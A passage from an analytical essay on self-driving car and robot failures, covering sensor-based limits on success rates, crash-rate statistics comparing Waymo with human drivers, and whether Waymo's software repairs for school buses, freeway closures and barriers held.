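Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, developed a way to calculate such limits. They start with the highest success rate the robot could achieve without its sensors, by always carrying out the best fixed plan. They then measure how much information the sensors provide about the robot's surroundings. These two quantities set an upper limit on the success rate of any policy, whether a large neural network or a hand-written program, regardless of its computing power.

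The cable example shows how this works. Suppose half the cables are live, and the robot succeeds if it crosses the dead ones and stops at the live ones. Without any information, it can be right at most half the time. If p is the highest possible success rate and the sensors provide I bits of information about the cable, the ceiling is the largest p for which

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) ≤ I

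If the camera provides no information about the current (I = 0), the robot's highest possible success rate p is 50 percent. A poor detector of the current that provides a tenth of a bit raises this limit to about 68 percent, and half a bit raises it to 89 percent. The robot needs a full bit to be right every time.

Majumdar and colleagues applied the method to a simulated robot that had to get past six randomly placed obstacles. The robot chose one of ten preset movements based on a depth sensor, which measures distances along a number of rays. With five rays, its chance of avoiding a collision was at most 79 percent, a limit calculated with 95 percent confidence. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor succeeded about 86 percent of the time, so no amount of training could make the five-ray robot as safe.

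The ceiling depends on the task as well as the sensor. In another of their examples, a robot has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Moving left once and then right twice takes it to the goal from every possible starting point. This fixed plan scores 3.425 points on average, close to the calculated ceiling of 3.5 for a robot whose sensor provides no information. A robot that always knew its position would average 4.1 points, so even with a useless sensor the robot can get more than 80 percent of the best possible score.

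Information missing from the current image may be available from earlier ones. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) describes robot learning in general as acting without access to the true state of the world, which the robot must infer from its history of observations and actions. When crossing traffic hid the police officer from the Waymo car, the car's sensors had already recorded the signal to stop. A policy with memory could have used that signal, so the failure was not strictly due to missing information.

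A car whose sensors cannot distinguish deep water from shallow can avoid every flood by stopping for all standing water, but it will then block traffic in front of puddles. If it drives through some water to keep traffic moving, it will sometimes enter a flood. Waymo's cars have made both mistakes, as one would expect if they judge depth poorly, but badly set priorities could produce the same pattern. The sensors' limit would also matter less if the car could judge depth from other clues, such as how far the water comes up the kerb or a map of the road's height.

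Missing information is a likely cause of failure when very different policies level off at about the same success rate, and when a person who sees only the robot's sensor data fails as well. Neither sign is conclusive, because a network may pick up patterns in the data that people miss. A better test is to add a sensor and change as little else as possible. Calculating the highest success rate the sensors allow would be better still, but it requires an accurate model of the sensors and of the situations the robot will meet. Majumdar and colleagues had both in their simulations, but nobody has a complete model of a city street. They mention the dispute over whether a Tesla that relies on cameras alone can be as safe as a Waymo car with its wider set of sensors, but they do not calculate an answer.

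When the information a robot needs really is missing from its sensor data, the failure shows a limit in principle for a robot with those sensors doing that task. Missing information is the only one of the five causes that sets a hard limit on every policy, and the limit applies equally to a hand-written program or a human operator with the same data. A better sensor raises the limit, so the failure is also partly a design fault if the company knew a suitable sensor was available and chose not to fit it.

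## Measuring how often failures happen and comparing them with people

Any of these causes can make a machine fail once an hour or once in ten years. The frequency matters for safety, and it also helps distinguish a gap in training from a practical limit, because the two differ mainly in how quickly failures become rarer as a system gains experience. News coverage tends to list incidents instead. In June 2026, CNN published an investigation based on hundreds of reports of Waymo cars running red lights, coming too close to pedestrians or entering places they shouldn't have, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Headlines such as The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) add that the incidents are multiplying, but a growing fleet can have more incidents even while its cars are getting safer.

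### Rates and exposure

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of miles, hours or encounters observed. Suppose a company's cars drive 50 million miles in a year and have 100 incidents, or two per million miles. The next year, the fleet grows fivefold, each car drives as far as before, and better software halves the rate. The cars now drive 250 million miles and have 250 incidents, 2.5 times as many as before, even though the rate has fallen to one per million miles.

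Waymo's fleet has quintupled to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. If each car drives as far as before and the incident rate per mile stays the same, there should be about five times as many incidents. The raw count still matters to a fire chief, who has to deal with every blocked street regardless of how many miles the fleet drove without incident.

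The unit of exposure also affects the result, because

failures per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter

If a company expands into a rainier city, its cars will meet more flooded lanes per mile, so their flood failures per mile will rise even if the software hasn't changed. Failures per encounter are a better measure of ability, but calculating them requires counting the encounters that went well, and usually only the company has the logs to do that.

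### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A fleet that has driven n miles without a death may still have a death rate above zero. If the true rate is p per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The highest rate they can't reject is the one for which

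e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if no event occurs in n miles, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n per mile. The rule also works for encounters. A fleet that handled 300 flooded lanes without a mistake probably fails in no more than about one in 100, provided future flooded lanes resemble those 300.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives

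n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate the safety of their cars by test-driving them before release.

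Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode when RAND published its estimate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the required 275 million, but it doesn't settle whether the cars are involved in fewer deaths. RAND's benchmark covers the whole country, including freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the death rate for human drivers has also varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and at 1.4 the required distance falls to 214 million. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

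The calculation also assumes that the death rate stays constant, but Waymo combines the miles driven by many software versions, and no single version has covered close to 271 million miles. Combining the miles also makes it hard to compare rates before and after a software fix.

### Comparing crashes with those of human drivers

Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag are much more common than fatal ones, so researchers can compare their rates after fewer miles. Waymo publishes the largest comparison. It counts the crashes in the reports it must file with NHTSA and divides by its driverless miles, which gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026.

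For human drivers in the same areas, Waymo estimates 3.77 per million. It bases this on police records and traffic counts, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. By this estimate, the rate for Waymo's cars is 82 percent lower. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the difference about 74 percent, so most of the difference doesn't depend on that assumption.

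Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That figure is less certain because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Even if the human rate is exactly right, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it couldn't get the police report in time, so a few missing reports could change the result noticeably.

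The comparison also depends on the city. Waymo's injury-crash rates are similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but it estimates the human rates at 6.71 and 2.49. The estimated reduction is therefore 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rates differ.

Waymo's researchers published earlier versions of this comparison in peer-reviewed papers, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises. The first found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. A second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it also found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries.

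Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re instead used insurance claims to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent compared with people driving newer cars with modern driver assistance, so the lack of this technology in older cars explains little of the difference.

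The most independent estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute's researchers took company crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the automation wasn't engaged. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they kept the 22 percent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Engadget's figure of roughly 65 percent in one year appears to be a misreading of this result.

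| Comparison | Driverless miles | What it counts | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's latest data | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82% fewer |
| Waymo's latest data | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injuries or deaths | 95% fewer |
| Waymo's second peer-reviewed paper | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% fewer |
| Waymo's first peer-reviewed paper | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% fewer |
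| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injuries | 92% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes people would normally report to police | 68% fewer |

The percentages differ partly because the studies count different things. IIHS's 68 percent includes many minor crashes, so it is consistent with Waymo's 95 percent. IIHS also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

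The large number of human miles in the IIHS study makes the human crash rate more precise, though a common objection is that Waymo drove far fewer. People drove 222 billion miles in the same places, compared with Waymo's 50 million, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of Waymo crashes. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. It had 64, which is compatible with a true reduction of about 60 to 76 percent.

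Mistakes in deciding which crashes to count are a more serious concern, but the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 140 crashes to erase the difference. The results for individual cities are weaker. IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, it found a rate 4 percent higher than the human rate.

As its fleet grew, Waymo continued to report 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, first after about 170 million miles and again after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Because these figures are cumulative, they can hide a recent change. If the crash rate had doubled in the three months to June 2026, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 to about 79 percent.

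### Empty cars and other people's mistakes

Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty car, which has no passengers to injure. In the crashes he compared from 2021 to 2024, somebody was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of those with human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity. This adjustment is approximate because occupied cars may also drive on different routes and at different times from empty ones.

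Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, so Waymo argues that empty cars don't explain the difference. This is a good answer, because the figure also doesn't rely on the correction for unreported crashes.

All of these rates include crashes regardless of who caused them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined who was responsible for 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, somebody ran into a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo. In the remaining four, responsibility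 was mixed or unclear.

This review relied on Waymo's own descriptions, which may understate its cars' role. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other, based on companies' crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only seven. A careful human reader may do better than the model, but would be working from the same descriptions.

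Jang therefore used the points of contact to determine which vehicle struck the other in rear-end crashes. Among the more severe ones, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the two are equally common. This fits Understanding AI's conclusion that other drivers make most of the obvious mistakes, but the ratio could understate the driverless cars' role if they brake in ways that make others hit them. Waymo reports 48 percent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, but its cars might have achieved that by rarely hitting the vehicle ahead, even if they are hit from behind no less often.

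Jang's method compares types of crashes, so it doesn't need mileage data and covers every company. But without mileage data, it can't show who crashes more often.

Little is known about Tesla's crash rate. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, but gives no figures. Understanding AI counted two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August until its review in 2026, and notes that Tesla redacts almost all the important details. Without knowing how many miles the robotaxis drove, we can't tell whether two injury crashes is a good record or a terrible one. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless miles. Tesla's reported accidents can't be compared directly with Waymo's 82 percent, because they are a count rather than a rate and may include minor bumps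 as well as injuries.

### An attentive driver in Santa Monica

The average human driver is a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than this average is better than nothing but not good enough. Waymo therefore also compares its software with an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the danger. Nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver. It can only simulate what would have happened with that driver in a particular scene.

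One such scene happened outside an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, during the morning drop-off. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of a car stopped in a queue and hurried across the road from behind a large SUV. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

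Waymo says that its car had slowed to 6 mph by the time it hit her, which a human driver could not have matched, as Understanding AI reports. To check such a claim, an analyst needs the distance D at which the child came into view, the car's speed v, the driver's reaction time t and the braking rate a. The impact speed then follows from

(impact speed)² = v² − 2a(D − vt)

The NTSB has published the car's speed but not the other values or the impact speed, so the rest of this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the girl came into view 5.1 metres ahead and the car could brake at 7 m/s².

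| Driver | Speed before braking | Reaction time | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 17 mph | 0.2 seconds | 6 mph |
| Attentive person | 17 mph | 0.5 seconds | 14 mph |
| Attentive person | 17 mph | 0.7 seconds | 17 mph |
| More cautious person | 12 mph | 0.5 seconds | No impact |

At equal speeds, the software does much better because it reacts sooner. But the cautious person avoids the child altogether by slowing down beforehand, and much of the dispute is about the speed chosen before the child appears. The Waymo was below the 25 mph limit, but it was only 40 feet past a 15 mph zone, and Understanding AI asks whether it should have been more careful next to a school at drop-off time. Starting the comparison when the child appears assumes that an attentive driver would also have been going 17 mph.

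If the SUV hid the girl completely, no driver could have reacted to her earlier. But a person could have inferred from the school and the queue of cars that a child might appear. If Waymo's software recognised these signs but kept its speed because of a rule, the collision would suggest a design fault. If the software didn't connect these signs with hidden children, a gap in training would be more likely. The NTSB was still investigating when it published these facts, and NHTSA had opened its own investigation.

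### What crash rates miss

A self-driving car can fail without hitting anyone, for example by freezing in a junction. In March 2026, a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* notes that such delays rarely appear in the reports Waymo must send to the federal government, because those cover collisions.

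Crash rates also miss some physical injuries, including some caused by cars stopping. Workplace-safety data obtained by TechCrunch and cited by Engadget list dozens of injuries to people test-driving Waymo and Zoox cars in 2025, including whiplash from sudden stops. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes that didn't touch its car, as police data on human drivers do. In one of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, a Waymo had stopped on a freeway and a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

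Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars couldn't handle many of the difficult situations that people face. The argument is convincing for situations that lead to a crash when a driver handles them badly, such as another car running a red light. It's much less convincing for a closed road or a fire scene, where a car can avoid a crash by stopping but still be in the way.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA sent a letter to all developers of driverless cars, complaining that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when a system works as built but isn't adequate for the situation. It also rejected the industry's usual explanation, writing that "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge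 cases.'" It told the companies to focus on the problem immediately and said it would meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

The letter doesn't give the number of incidents or encounters, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. NHTSA's point about rarity is still reasonable. If a car passed an active emergency scene once every 20,000 miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week would pass 200 scenes a week. If the fleet obstructed crews at two of them, it would fail at one percent of the scenes. A fire department would find that rate alarming, even though one failure per two million miles sounds excellent.

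A company whose cars pass hundreds of emergency scenes can't easily blame failures there on a shortage of recordings. That makes a practical limit a less plausible explanation, and a gap in training or a design fault a more plausible one. The scenes may still be difficult because they vary so much, since a fire with hoses across the road has little in common with a shooting. To test this, companies would have to publish failures per encounter for each kind of scene. A comparison with people would need the same figures for human drivers, who also block ambulances and, as NHTSA notes, can be fined or jailed for it.

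Driverless cars can cause a lot of trouble without a serious crash. Four days before the letter, more than 100,000 people came to the San Francisco waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. Waymo cars blocked junctions as the crowd tried to leave, delaying some people by more than three hours, according to Entrepreneur. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park near the Golden Gate Bridge, and that some ran out of power. SlashGear puts the number of cars affected at around a dozen.

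SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars queued behind a disabled one at one corner instead of driving around it. Elsewhere in the city, two Waymo cars drove over lit fireworks. An empty one caught fire, and a passenger in the other filmed the sparks around her. Waymo said nobody was hurt in either case.

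Waymo blamed the delays on extreme congestion and, in its statement to Gazetteer SF for *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, on unplanned road closures. It said its roadside team had worked with the city to clear the cars. The explanation is partly fair, because human drivers were stuck in the same traffic. But congestion and closures don't explain why cars waited behind a disabled one that other drivers managed to pass. The flat batteries look like an operating fault, since a company can send its cars to a large event with more charge or keep them away.

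The events of that night also don't fit the rule of three or the confidence intervals above, which treat failures as independent. That assumption is roughly right for two injury crashes on different days, but cars that run the same software can fail together when they meet the same closed road. If 30 of them stop in one park, an analyst could count 30 failures or one, which would change the failure rate thirtyfold.

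Engadget reports that a malfunction in Wuhan stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. Ten cars that each stop for five minutes on different days cause far less trouble than ten that block one junction together, but the number of stops per mile is the same in both cases. A city would find it more useful to know how many cars stopped at once, for how long, and whether an ambulance could still get through.

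## Checking whether a repair holds

If these failures are engineering problems, a repair should last and should cover close variants of the situation that prompted it. A car that now waits for one stopped school bus should also wait for a bus of another make, or one it approaches from a side street. Waymo has announced repairs to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, driving into closed freeway lanes, and hitting chains and gates. Its recall filings and later incidents allow a rough check of how well each repair worked.

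### School buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around its front, close to students getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo told NHTSA in its recall filing that a software release had caused the problem. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and installed a correction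 between 5 and 17 November. In the corrected software, getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over waiting for a bus with active signals.

By this account the failure was a design fault, because the cars recognised the bus and responded to it before something else took priority. But the account doesn't cover every incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, refers to 19 documented incidents in Austin alone. At least seven of those must have had another cause, led to no citation or been missed in Waymo's analysis. Some incidents may also be older than the release, since *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools count theirs from May 2025.

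Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the repair. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports five violations after 5 November, when Waymo told the Austin school district that the updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the rollout took another 12 days. But Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which the rollout delay can't explain. It puts the total at 24.

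In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, and two or three more violations followed. A test that short could reveal only common faults. By the rule of three, the cars would have to pass about 3,000 buses without a mistake to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. The session may have been more useful for collecting data. Waymo told The Independent (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*) that it had worked with the district to record "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo also suspected a problem with recognising the signals, which the November change in priorities would not have fixed.

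### The wrong answer on 12 January

One of the later violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that encountered a school bus on an Austin street at about 7:55 a.m. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

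The November repair may have worked here, because the car stopped and didn't move until a human agent gave it a wrong answer. That answer was an operating fault, but a gap in training may have contributed, because a car that reliably recognised flashing lights would have had less need to ask. The agent may also have had a poor view, since a strobing light is dark part of the time and a still image can miss it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

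An analyst checking whether the software repair held should count this incident separately, although the children at the bus stop were in the same danger whether the software or the agent made the mistake.

### When most incidents come after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query is an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

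The public can't check the count behind this statement. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Those figures date from late 2025, and by January Austin's school district had reported 24 and Atlanta's had reported nine. NHTSA's document lists eight citations from Austin and marks the total as confidential, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

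Even with a full count, finding that most incidents came after the fix would not prove that it had failed, because the period after the fix is much longer than the one before and the fleet has grown. Similarly, Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

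A fairer comparison divides the incidents by vehicle-months, the number of cars multiplied by the months they were in service. Suppose a company's 1,000 cars had 15 school bus violations in the three months before a software repair, and the company had 30 in the year after it. Two thirds of the violations came after the repair.

The company had 1,600 cars from December to March and 2,400 from April to November, which makes 25,600 vehicle-months. The rate fell 77 percent, from 5 violations per 1,000 vehicle-months to about 1.2. This overstates the reduction, because cars can't pass school buses during the holidays. If schools were closed for half a month in winter and for three months between April and November, only 17,600 vehicle-months count. The rate is then 1.7, a reduction of 66 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 37 to 82 percent.

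The repair seems to have prevented most of the violations. But the result changes if the company splits the year in two:

| Period | Vehicle-months in term time | Violations | Violations per 1,000 vehicle-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to November, before the repair | 3,000 | 15 | 5.0 |
| December to March | 5,600 | 30 | 5.4 |
| April to November | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |

The December repair had no measurable effect, and something that happened around the end of March stopped the violations. Anyone who looked only at the average for the whole year would have credited the wrong repair.

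Something like this may have happened in Austin. The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, after about 13 weeks of school, or roughly 1.5 a week. It counted five or six more by mid-January, in about five weeks of school, or about one a week. Luck could easily account for the difference. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. At one a week, it would have received about 20 in the school weeks between April and early November, so luck can't explain receiving none. By the rule of three, the rate is now probably no more than one in every six or seven weeks of school.

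Waymo's statement is therefore some evidence that whatever it changed during the winter worked, but it makes the November repair look less effective. If the violations ended in March, nearly all those after the repair happened in about 15 school weeks. The period before the repair was about as long, so the slight majority of violations that came afterwards is what we would expect if the repair had done little. This assumes that citations follow the same trend as incidents. NHTSA may have counted incidents that never led to a citation, and some of those could be more recent.

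The figure also depends on how violations are detected. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on somebody noticing a violation. He adds that Waymo could use bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from buses. That would end the citations without making the software any better at handling a stopped bus. Waymo credits improvements to the cars' behaviour but has not said publicly which change was responsible.

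Austin's police also compared Waymo with human drivers. They had issued more than 7,000 violations to all drivers, and about 98 percent of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. But if 7,000 violations fell at random on 500,000 drivers, more than 99 percent of those caught would be caught only once, even if nobody learned anything, so the police figure doesn't show that people learn from a fine better than Waymo's software does. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped school buses that each group met. Waymo's safety chief has said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, but that figure is too vague for a calculation and may include moving buses. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

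### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried at least twice to fix how its cars handle freeway closures. Its filing with NHTSA describes one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to help the cars better notice and respond to closures. This first repair failed in less than a month. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, a closure that looked different from the ones in Phoenix.

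Waymo then stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Passengers had noticed problems with speed in these zones. In *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, one man told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs and lights. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and expanded remote assistance. It resumed freeway service on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update.

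The second repair lasted longer, but it didn't hold either. According to AutoSpies, the November recall, 26E086, lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives the California DMV's dates for two incidents. Three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. If all these dates are right, the three incidents on 9 November are separate from the one involving three cars on Route 101.

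On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from California's freeways. It said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The Straits Times reported on 20 November that the company was still working on a remedy. A spokesperson had described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

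A rough calculation shows no sign of a large improvement. Waymo's robotaxis began using California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). If about 3,500 cars were in service over the six months to mid-May, the 13 events in the June filing come to about 0.6 per 1,000 vehicle-months. If about 4,200 cars were in service over the four and a half months from 25 June, the 11 events in the November recall also come to about 0.6. Both counts may be incomplete. The June filing mentions "other events" without giving a count, and the November list starts in October, more than three months after service resumed. Waymo may also have driven many more freeway miles in the second period, in which case the rate per mile fell.

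All 13 events in the June filing happened on three days, and every Waymo car that reaches a badly marked closure can fail there. The share of closures where at least one car failed would therefore be a better measure of the software's ability than the number of events.

In April the cars missed ramp signs, in May they drove between cones, and in November one tried to get past a moving police closure. Similarly, the delivery robot learned to cross hoses and then stopped at a branch. The car failures could mean that each kind of closure needs its own repair, which would be a practical limit if there are enough kinds. Three rounds of failures are too few to establish this, and the May events may have come partly from misplaced priorities, which more examples of cones would not correct.

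### Chains and gates

The repair for chains and gates is an older case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and says that Waymo cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers because of how they detected or responded to them. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024, for a total of 16 collisions and no injuries. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* mentions "at least seven", which matches only the first group.

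Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began its investigation, and it improved the software in several steps. The release of 7 November 2024 completed the repair, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December. The collision on 11 December happened during the rollout, so it is unclear whether that car had the new version.

In its May 2025 filing, Waymo said that the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but it didn't give a rate before or after. The rollout had ended four and a half months earlier, so Waymo could have included a count for that period. The nine collisions before the update had come at a rate of about one a month. At that rate, there was only about a 1 percent chance of going four and a half months without one. A report of no new collisions would therefore have been good evidence that the repair worked, at least if the fleet had stayed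 the same size. The filing neither reports any new collisions nor states that there were none.

It would also help to know how the cars now handle other thin or stationary objects. Waymo had also recalled more than 670 cars in 2024 after one of them hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. KTVU also quotes NHTSA as saying that several of the incidents it was investigating involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". A general repair would reduce collisions with poles, chains, gates and objects nobody had thought to test, such as a rope, while a patch might help only with chains.

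### Telling a general repair from a patch

The description of a remedy gives some idea of how widely it should work. The school bus correction changed a priority that applies to every stopped bus, so it should have worked for any bus the car recognised. The freeway remedy combined better recognition, which could help at unannounced closures, with a list of planned closures, which adds no ability, like Waymo's restrictions after the San Antonio flood.

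Engineers can test a repair on variants of the situation that they held back while developing it. For school buses, they could record encounters with different makes of bus, patterns of lights, directions of approach and times of day, and use only half of these combinations to develop the repair. Suppose the car failed in 10 percent of the encounters in each half before the repair. If it now fails in 1 percent of the half used for development and 2 percent of the held-back half, the repair is fairly general. If it still fails in 8 percent of the held-back half, the repair is mostly a patch for the encounters used to develop it.

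The test should also include situations in which the car should keep going. A car that stops for every parked bus with its lights off would never be cited for passing one, but it would block many streets. Related tasks should be tested too. Koopman notes that a stop sign on a bus or in a crossing guard's hand has a different meaning from one on a post, so a system that learns mainly from ordinary driving may handle these signs poorly. If the repair improved how the car responds to temporary stop signals in general, the car might also do better with crossing guards.

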